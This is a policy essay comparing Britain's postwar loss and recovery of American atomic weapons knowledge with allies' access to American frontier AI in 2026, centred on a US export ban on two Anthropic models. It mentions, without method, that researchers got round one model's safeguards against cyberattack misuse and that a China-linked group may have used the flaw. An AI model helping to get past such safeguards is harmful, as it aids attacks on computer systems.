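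Britain's first atomic test came five years and nine months after the decision to build a bomb, and almost seven years after ministers approved the plutonium plant. Between 1946 and 1953 Hinton's organisation spent £72 million, Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons establishment more than £9.5 million. The total, about £108 million, was more than six times the highest wartime estimate for the plutonium route, although it also included general research and a uranium enrichment plant. For comparison, Britain's defence budget in 1948 was £600 million.

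The British bomb was disappointing as leverage. Britain had just shown that it could do what the Americans had done seven years before, but on 1 November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a far larger one by fusing light atoms. The joint committee of Congress saw little benefit in exchanging information with Britain. The bomb was also of limited military use at first. The RAF received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft that could carry them until 1955.

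### The attempt to merge the programmes

Three years before the test, the two governments had discussed an arrangement that might have made a separate British programme unnecessary. The officials and scientists who met at Princeton in January 1949 agreed that the three countries should coordinate their projects closely and exchange all information, including on weapons. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the group objected to a separate British effort because its plants would be easier to attack and would use scarce uranium less efficiently, and because Britain would waste money and skilled people copying what the Americans already had. The group did not think helping Britain would much affect when the Soviet Union got a bomb.

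In return, Britain would have to agree to put plants wherever it made military sense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought this ruled out Britain. They had advised in September 1948 that if the United States restored the wartime partnership, Britain should keep no uranium stockpiles, production plants or weapons factories in the home islands. American officials had already suggested that the British make their bombs in Canada. The head of the British scientific mission replied that many in the British military thought Canada just as vulnerable.

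The Atomic Energy Commission could not agree on how to proceed. Lilienthal wanted to settle on full cooperation first and work out the conditions later. Strauss would release no weapons data until Britain had promised not to stockpile bombs or the materials for them. His demand was reasonable if the aim was a single programme in North America, but it would have required Britain to give up its independent capability before learning what it would get in return.

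The U.S. State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists documents showing that Truman discussed the policy at Blair House, his temporary residence, on 14 July 1949, and that Congress's joint committee took it up on 20 and 27 July. The matter did not stay secret, and two days after the Blair House meeting the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Atomic Bomb Secrets* (1949) that Britain and Canada were bitter about the American monopoly and that officials in Washington would not deny that relations were badly strained.

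The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about five years before the British had expected it. The test ended the American monopoly that secrecy was meant to protect. The agreement giving the United States all the Congo uranium was also about to run out. The Americans offered to give Britain access to some of their bombs if it cut back its own programme. Most of these bombs would stay in North America, and Britain would store only the components that war plans required. The British replied that depending on others for such a weapon was not "compatible with our status as a first class power". They proposed instead to limit their own production in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs kept in Britain under British control.

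The Americans were offering access to bombs. Britain also wanted access to knowledge and a say over the bombs' use, and it was willing to give up much of its own production to get them. Its answer to the first offer was sensible, though it sounds vain. A year later Truman's officials took less than a day to withdraw his promise to consult Attlee about using the bomb, and a promise to release bombs stored in America would have depended on the same people. The British counter-offer was a good bargain for Britain because it would have supplied usable weapons well before 1952. Strauss, Hickenlooper and Vandenberg all opposed it.

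### Fuchs and the argument about security

On 2 February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet agent then working at Harwell, and the talks did not recover. Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, defected to Moscow the following year.

After this, the American fear that shared secrets might reach Moscow was hard to dismiss, though a British official had indignantly rejected it in 1948. Each partner meant more people who knew the secrets but whom the Americans had not vetted themselves. Because a leak could not be undone, the United States had reason to demand very good security before sharing them.

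Excluding Britain did not keep secrets from people like Fuchs. He had learned most of what he gave away before the McMahon Act, at Los Alamos, where Groves was in charge of security. When the Act cut Britain off, Fuchs took what he knew home and did calculations for the British bomb. Soviet intelligence now had two weapons programmes to penetrate, and the Americans had no authority over security in the British one. They had passed up the chance to influence it. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Britain had invited them more than once to inspect its precautions, but by September 1948 they had not accepted.

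A separate programme brought risks beyond the waste and vulnerability that worried the Princeton group, because its engineers had to repeat work on dangerous materials without advice from people who had already done it. In October 1957 one of the air-cooled reactors at Windscale caught fire. The British chose the design and went on running it, so blaming the McMahon Act for the accident would go too far, but they had chosen air partly because they could not get helium.

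Neither side's argument is conclusive. Sharing information had helped Fuchs to spy, and the Americans had reason to worry about another spy. But by 1950 Britain already knew how to make a bomb and had decided to do so. Withholding the remaining information could delay the British bomb and make it more expensive, but the United States would give up any control over how Britain kept its secrets.

### The limited changes of 1954

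Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. By the end of that year his government was preparing amendments. In *Points which UK May Raise at Bermuda regarding Atomic Energy Questions*, MacArthur reports that Makins was anxious to keep Churchill from lecturing Eisenhower about broken promises just when things were going well, and thought the old grievances "should not be raked up again".

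American officials had practical reasons for telling their allies more. According to a policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, better-informed allies could plan their own defence properly, would keep helping to obtain uranium, and would be more likely to back the United States in a crisis, which would give it "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons". Eisenhower's officials thus hoped that sharing information would make allies less inclined to object to the bomb's use, whereas Roosevelt had given Britain the right to refuse consent in the Quebec Agreement.

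Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. Its provisions on sharing information can be inferred from the current law, the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, and its notes on later amendments. Under a formal agreement, the commission could share data on reactors and on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. This covered much of what Attlee had requested from Truman in 1946, but Britain had since built its own plants. The Defense Department could give allies the information they needed for planning, training their forces and assessing an enemy's weapons, provided it revealed nothing important about the design or manufacture of a bomb's nuclear parts.

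The distinction mattered because Eisenhower and Churchill had discussed letting British aircraft carry American bombs in wartime. To fit a bomb into an aircraft, the RAF had to know the bomb's weight and size and how it fell. An agreement of June 1955 let the Americans supply this kind of information. Under the resulting scheme, Project E, the RAF could use bombs that stayed in American custody, although Britain did not yet have access to American knowledge of how to make them.

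Even this limited cooperation was fragile. In June 1956 the Americans agreed to share the technology of nuclear submarine engines, which would have saved Britain millions of pounds. The joint committee disputed whether the 1954 Act permitted it and whether British security was good enough. Eisenhower, facing an election, withdrew the offer.

### "Substantial progress"

At the start of 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress for a much wider change that would give him discretion to cooperate with all of America's NATO allies. In hearings that January, members of the joint committee questioned his officials sharply about the danger of spreading nuclear weapons to more countries. The bill that passed in June was narrower than he had wanted, and he signed it on 2 July.

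The new law let the president authorise an exchange of secret information about atomic weapons with another country if the information was necessary to improve that country's ability to design, develop or make them. The country also had to be contributing substantially to the common defence, and the president had to find that sharing would not create an unreasonable risk. Above all, the law allowed exchanges only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a condition that remains in the U.S. Code.

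The section does not define "substantial progress". A definition was hardly necessary in 1958, because Britain was the only American ally that had tested a nuclear weapon. France did not test one until 1960. The condition addressed the committee's worry about proliferation, since helping a country that already had the bomb would not increase the number of nuclear powers.

The requirement that an ally first make good progress on its own weapons was hard on Canada, which had been a member of the wartime partnership and hosted its reactor work. Canada had supplied plutonium for the research behind the British bomb, but it could not qualify for the same exchange because it had not built a bomb of its own. The requirement also gave other allies that wanted American weapons secrets an awkward incentive to start developing nuclear weapons without them.

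Bush's committee had reasoned similarly in December 1942, when it refused to tell Britain about plants because Britain was not building any. In both cases the Americans shared most readily with a partner that was already doing the work. This rule counted against Britain while it relied on the United States, and Britain benefited only after it had spent eleven years and a great deal of money working without American help.

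### Why the Americans changed their minds

Eisenhower's government kept trying to restore Britain's access because he thought Britain had been treated badly. But he had thought so since at least 1953, and in 1956 Congress still stopped him from sharing a submarine engine.

The Suez crisis is a weaker explanation for the return of access. In October 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington, and American pressure forced them to withdraw. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, and Eisenhower both badly wanted to repair the damage. At their meeting in Bermuda that March they discussed basing American missiles in Britain. Macmillan's government presented the missile deal as proof that the quarrel was over, though the talks had begun before Suez. The crisis explains why both leaders wanted to make some generous gesture, but not why Congress would trust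 Britain with weapons designs.

Sputnik did far more to persuade Congress. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, badly shaking Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted. Six days later, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their resources. By 25 October he was in Washington, where Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the law. Macmillan was so worried that the Windscale fire would harm the negotiations that he had spare copies of the report on it destroyed, along with the printers' type.

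Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test took place on 8 November 1957, two weeks after Eisenhower had made his promise, so it cannot have caused the promise. Britain's earlier attempts that year had not worked as intended. These dates are a problem for the simplest form of the explanation most flattering to Britain, that its hydrogen bombs won back access. However, the Americans knew that Britain was getting close and had helped to arrange the trials.

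Members of Congress worried less about whether Britain could keep secrets once Sputnik suggested that the Soviet Union was ahead and Britain could make a hydrogen bomb by itself. Strauss, who had fought the exchange for a decade and now chaired the commission, came to support it while working on the details with Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's atomic authority. Sputnik best explains why Congress reopened the law in 1958, and Britain's bombs best explain why the exchange went to Britain alone. The atomic bomb tested at Monte Bello six years earlier had not been enough to restore access, which also took a British hydrogen bomb and the lucky timing of Sputnik.

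### What Britain gained

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment, and it took effect on 4 August. Macmillan called the agreement "the Great Prize". Its preamble, which the UK government quotes in a 2014 amendment, states that both countries "have made substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, so the treaty itself contains the wording that met the American legal test.

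At the end of August the Americans described nine of their weapon designs to a British team in Washington, and the British described seven of theirs. The Americans had expected to do most of the teaching. They were so interested in one British device, an untested hydrogen bomb, that Britain changed its test programme to fire it. The Atomic Energy Commission told the joint committee that some British advances would benefit the United States. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain had gained about two years of knowledge.

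American warhead designs also saved Britain money. The first version of its Yellow Sun hydrogen bomb cost £1.2 million. The second used an American warhead design adapted for British manufacture and cost £500,000, largely because it needed much less plutonium and uranium. The United States also sold Britain a complete submarine reactor with ten years' supply of fuel. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons.

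These were much better terms than Churchill had obtained at Quebec. Congress had authorised the exchange in advance, so a later president's officials could not claim to be unaware of it. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* generally bans the exchange of restricted data, but now makes an exception for cooperation under the amended law.

### What it accepted

Britain could not afford to develop a full range of weapons itself, and once it had access to American designs, it soon came to depend on them. In 1963 it agreed to buy Polaris missiles for its submarines, and it later agreed to buy Trident missiles. It fitted both with British warheads. Much of the spending on the Trident warhead went to the United States for materials, components and services, and there is evidence that the warhead's design resembles an American one.

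Dependence also limited Britain in less obvious ways. From 1962 Britain tested its weapons underground in Nevada, so British testing stopped when President George H. W. Bush halted tests there in October 1992. American intelligence analysts observed in 1974 that Britain could not properly pass on much of its nuclear and missile technology without American permission, because the technology had come from the United States. Britain had first accepted a restriction of this sort in article three of the Quebec Agreement.

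The 1958 agreement did not restore the right of consent that Attlee's government gave up in 1948. Britain's say over use comes from controlling its own weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, which the government laid before Parliament in 2024, calls the British deterrent "operationally independent" and credits the agreement with greatly reducing its cost. A prime minister can order a launch without asking Washington, but Britain needs American help to keep the missiles and warheads working over the years. If that help stopped, Britain would still have its submarines at first, but keeping their weapons working would become a serious and growing problem.

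### The agreement since 2024

For most of its life, part of the Mutual Defense Agreement needed regular renewal. Article III bis, which covers transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, was due to lapse at the end of 2024. An amendment dated 25 July 2024 removed this deadline by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024", according to the text published by the UK government (2024), and took effect on 14 November 2024. The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers removing the deadline the key change (*The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024).

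With the deadline removed, Britain no longer has to seek an extension every ten years from whichever administration is in office, but Parliament and Congress have lost a regular occasion to look at the arrangement.

The amendment also lets Britain send submarine propulsion technology and information to the United States as well as receive it. Although the Ministry of Defence describes the agreement as "enduring", another change covers what happens to shared information if it ends.

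The two governments also confirmed that they will settle any disagreement about what the text means by consulting each other, without referring it to an outside body. Attlee had no outside body to appeal to in 1946 either, but he was asking for designs Britain did not have. In a dispute today, a British government would already have its own warheads, its own weapons laboratory and more than sixty years of exchanged designs that the Americans cannot take back.

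## Allied governments and access to American frontier AI

Allies that rely on American AI have nothing as secure as those designs. A British hospital that uses a frontier model sends its questions over the internet to an American company's computers. Because the hospital never has the model itself, the company can end the service at any time, and so can a government with the power to give the company orders. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreign user's access to two new models, and it refused Britain's request for an exemption.

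### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests that might help someone attack a computer system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, because people who defend computer systems have to look for the same weaknesses as attackers. Only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it.

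At 5.21 p.m. that Friday the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" wherever located (Bloomberg, 2026). The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The order therefore treated Britain the same as China, and it covered a bank in London, a Canadian engineer in California on a temporary visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff.

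Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to a person familiar with the company, it had 90 minutes to do so (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The concern arose after researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that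 weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the flaw. According to Nolan, Semafor said it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic told the site that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

Both accounts may be largely true. Anthropic later trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, so there was something to fix. But if much weaker models could do the same work, as the company's tests indicated, cutting off access to two models did little to make anyone safer.

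Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Mythos 5 returned more slowly, at first only to US-based organisations with federal approval (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026), while Anthropic kept negotiating for its foreign partners.

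### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend of the ban lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. An official told the New York Post (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026) that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical" because the United States was trying to make the models safe for users everywhere.

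For the first two weeks this was a fair answer. Users could exploit a flaw in the safeguards as easily from a British account as from any other, and Anthropic could not have told British users from the rest. The answer was much weaker after 26 June, when Lutnick was approving organisations by name and letting their foreign employees use the less protected of the two models. The same arrangement that could admit a French engineer at an American power company could have admitted a British engineer at a British one, so from then on the administration was choosing to leave allies out.

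G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, during the first week of the ban. Trump and Amodei were both there, but the leaders did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. Britain got Fable 5 back two weeks later because the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled their dispute in talks that included no allies.

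### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. But no export control had targeted specific AI models before, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

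The letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is poorly suited to a worldwide order. The order's defenders would have to argue that any foreign access creates a risk of the model reaching Beijing. By that argument, British access is dangerous because of what someone else might do with the model.

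It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone in London who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or the code that runs it. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

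The department's best argument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers gradually hands over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay has a good reply, which is that the regulations on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with patience, work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

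On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department, calling the order a "significant new application" of its powers, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department lifted the controls but did not give up its claim to the power, so it could impose them again in the same way.

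### The first look

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an order of a much milder kind. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, he gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. It works in three steps:

- The National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, uses secret tests of a model's skill in cyberattack and defence to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
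- The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
- The government and the developer together choose which trusted partners get the model early.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a licence requirement for releasing AI models. He had put off an earlier version because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

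The order does not mention allies. It does not bar a British bank or a German ministry from becoming a trusted partner, but only the American government and an American company have a say in the choice.

After 12 June the arrangement seemed less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Allies had no part in the first release (AFP, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group in Washington, argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of the government's recent conduct when it "voluntarily" agreed to wait.

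When the ban ended, Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. It said it hoped this might become a template for global coordination, but it offered the early access only to the US government.

### Who chooses the recipients

Until July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their most powerful models before everyone else. On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was taking over that decision. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central body whose approval companies would need before giving any partner a new model. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both companies' existing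 lists of partners also needed approval.

A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases by private companies. This did not contradict the reports, which were mostly about who would get access, and Trump's order had already given the government a part in choosing recipients. It was unclear whether a company could insist on a partner the government did not want, but one that had seen Fable 5 become unavailable on a Friday evening probably would not have tried.

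In early August, the leading AI companies agreed to a finished version of the framework at a White House meeting. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders could not learn which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. American companies found this frustrating as well. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

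An allied government that cannot see the criteria cannot know whether it failed to meet them or was never considered. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles allow the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. But the Act binds the companies, not the US government. If Washington forbade a company to show Brussels a model, the company would have to break either US or EU law, or keep the model out of Europe.

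### The basis of the AI Security Institute's access

Britain learns about American models mainly through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with the US government and private testers.

In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute their models. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a summary of reports in The Telegraph and Politico, gives the official reason, which was that the United States should be the first to test American developers' systems. Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object,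 and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1.

By 11 October the White House had reversed its ban. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called this a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to argue for tougher AI security and international regulation.

The administration's wish to test first did not quite justify its request. The executive order already gave the US government up to 30 days to test each model first, and Britain could have tested it after that. Stopping the institute's testing altogether went further, because it made the United States the only government to test the models.

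Any undertakings the companies had given the institute did not keep its access open. A request from the White House was enough to close it, without a licence requirement or a formal order. A company with a legal duty to the institute would have had some reason to refuse, or at least to ask for the request in writing. In practice, the institute had access only as long as the companies were willing to give it and the White House was willing to let them.

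In 1944, James Chadwick kept British scientists inside the Manhattan Project by making them useful to Groves. The institute likewise has skilled people whom American companies want testing their models. That probably helped bring about the reversal, although neither government has published its reasons. But the United States has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so British help is again valuable but not essential.

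### What allies have

The table sorts what allied governments and companies had in the second half of 2026 by the three things a partner may want.

| | What allies have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to knowledge | British testing of some models and safeguards before release | The methods by which the companies train their models |
| Access to the product | Paid use of models on general sale, and for some bodies the use of special cybersecurity models | In almost every case, the weights |
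| A say over use | Their own laws, and their own decisions about what to buy | Any vote on who receives a model or how the US government uses it |

The institute's testers learn what a model can do and how easily someone can misuse it. A government needs to know both before it lets hospitals or banks rely on the model. British scientists left Los Alamos able to design a bomb, but the institute's testers do not learn how to build a frontier model, and nobody could train one from a report on its safeguards.

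Access to the product has widened unevenly since the summer. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, a European Commission spokesman said in early July that the EU already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, but was still negotiating for Mythos. Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI in November, and that NATO personnel built and ran AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in an exercise that month. Allies were not shut out as newer models appeared, but each arrangement depended on an American company that in turn depended on its government's consent. A NATO commander who builds a plan around such a model therefore cannot be sure of having it in a crisis.

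No ally has even a formal say over how the United States uses frontier AI, comparable to the one Churchill obtained over the atomic bomb at Quebec. A supplier, Anthropic, came closest to seeking one when it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A foreign customer that wanted to restrain American use of the same models would have much less bargaining power than the company that makes them.

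### The arguments over the ban

The administration's main argument was security. A model that finds weaknesses in software faster than nearly any human expert is dangerous in the wrong hands, and once officials believed that its safeguards had failed, waiting might have caused harm. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic before using export controls as a last resort.

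The obvious weakness in this argument is that the order applied to foreigners, although anyone could have used the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Leeds lost it. The likely reply is that the Commerce Department used the law it had. Export controls apply to foreigners, and Trump had ruled out domestic licensing ten days earlier. That explains the form of the order, but it also means allies lost access partly because the United States had no suitable law. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

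Trump also made an argument about what allies contribute, telling Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business. Henry Stimson had made much the same point in October 1942 about Britain's share of the work on the bomb. Europe's share of AI is also small. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo economic research institute, put it at less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

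But European governments do have things the Americans want. In the last week of the ban the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure critical minerals and the supply chain for AI. They do not appear to have made access to the models a condition of joining. Britain made the same choice in January 1948, when it let the Americans have the Congo uranium and left the exchange of information for officials to settle later.

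The allies complained most about dependence. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from these companies if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. Al Carns, a British MP, pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was more worried about defence, because the most capable models were already being used in drones and cybersecurity. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008 and warned against letting critical systems depend on a single provider.

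In the administration's defence, it restored general access in less than three weeks, and allied users could still use Anthropic's older models and competitors' models in the meantime. Macron's threat was also hard to take seriously, since European officials were asking for more access to Mythos the day after the ban ended. But even a short interruption can do lasting damage to an ally's plans. A hospital cannot responsibly rely on a model to read its scans if it might lose access on a Friday evening, even briefly.

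Some allies objected chiefly to the lack of consultation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners "included in the process" so that they could apply similar controls, rather than having controls imposed on them. An official who believed that attackers were about to use a dangerous flaw could reasonably have acted first and called allies afterwards. But that would justify a delay of only a day or two, and the controls lasted 18 days.

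The ban also undercut the administration's own policy. Since July 2025 it had been promoting packages of American AI chips, software and models to allies, with faster export licences for participating companies (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Allies considering a package now had to take into account that the US government could switch part of it off.

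### How far the comparison with 1946 goes

In both 1946 and 2026, the American government made a general rule restricting foreigners' access for reasons that had little to do with Britain, and it made no exception for a close ally. Both rules also applied to people who had worked on the technology. The McMahon Act could keep British physicists from their own wartime reports, and Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks from models that some of them had presumably helped build.

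The McMahon Act was a statute, so only Congress could change it, and Britain waited twelve years for full cooperation to return. A cabinet secretary imposed the 2026 ban by letter and lifted it the same way 18 days later. This was much better for Britain in the short run, but it may be less of an advantage in the long run, because the same official could withdraw access again in an afternoon, without a hearing or a vote. Britain could rely on the 1958 agreement because Congress had authorised it. Allied users of American AI have had no such assurance, although there are proposals for one.

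British users also benefited from the models being on sale. Nobody in 1946 lost business because British engineers could not see Hanford, and the American public barely noticed. In 2026 the ban cut off Americans along with everyone else, took a new product from a company preparing to go public, and prompted more than 170 technology executives to sign a letter of protest. This put pressure on the administration to settle quickly, though British users had no influence of their own. Allies have less of this protection with a model like Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. The approved American organisations could keep using it while allies waited, and few voters or shareholders would have known.

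The greatest difference is that the United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946 and has no monopoly on AI. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computers can download one and run it indefinitely, and no government can recall it. Anthropic found in its own tests that one of these models, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the disputed report. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Singapore has built its national programme on them. Attlee had no other supplier to turn to, but an American official who wants to withhold a model from an ally now has to consider who will supply the ally instead.

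Chinese models are not a full substitute. RUSI reports that closed models are still better at the hardest work on exploiting software flaws, and a defence ministry would have other reasons to hesitate before relying on Chinese software. An ally that downloads a Chinese model's weights can also run and adapt the model without learning how to train the next one.

Britain has therefore begun to pay for AI of its own, as it did with the bomb. The government has set up a £500 million fund for British developers, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. On 2 December 2026 ministers named the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). These sums are small beside the revenue of Anthropic alone,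 which DW put at nearly $47 billion a year in June. Britain's first atomic bomb came seven years after the American one and did little by itself to restore access to American atomic information. A British model that far behind would be of little use, but one a year behind could still keep a hospital or a warship running after Washington had withdrawn access to the best American models.

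## Cloud providers and investors as partners in an AI project

Allied governments buy AI from American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from cloud providers. These providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, run very large data centres for other organisations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also invested in developers they supply, so they are closer to these projects than any allied government and look harder to cut off. Unlike Britain, which contributed scientists and ore to the Manhattan Project, they own the data centres that the developers use.

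### What a host holds

A provider that runs a developer's models, its host, may have up to five things.

| What the host has | What it gives the host |
|---|---|
| The computers | The power to stop the model running, but no right to use it |
| A stored copy of the weights | Custody of the product, though contracts, and sometimes encryption, stand in the way of using it |
| A share of the developer's sales | Money |
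| Shares in the developer | Money, and sometimes votes |
| A licence | Access to the product, and access to knowledge if it covers training methods |

Access depends mostly on the licence. Under Project E in the 1950s, the Royal Air Force could use American bombs that stayed in American custody. A cloud host without a licence is in the opposite position, with custody of the model's weights but no right to use them for itself.

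A licence lets a cloud provider decide how to use a model in its own products, but gives it no say over how the developer or the US government uses the same model. Shares might give it that say if they carry enough votes. The provider also has leverage because it runs the computers and can threaten to switch them off.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has the most extensive rights that any host has made public. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it could until 2030 use OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, in products such as its Copilot assistant. Other companies' software could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure.

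These rights had a serious weakness because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it had publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. Britain had a similar problem with the Quebec Agreement, under which information about plants depended on bringing the project to "fruition", a word that, unlike AGI, nobody had defined.

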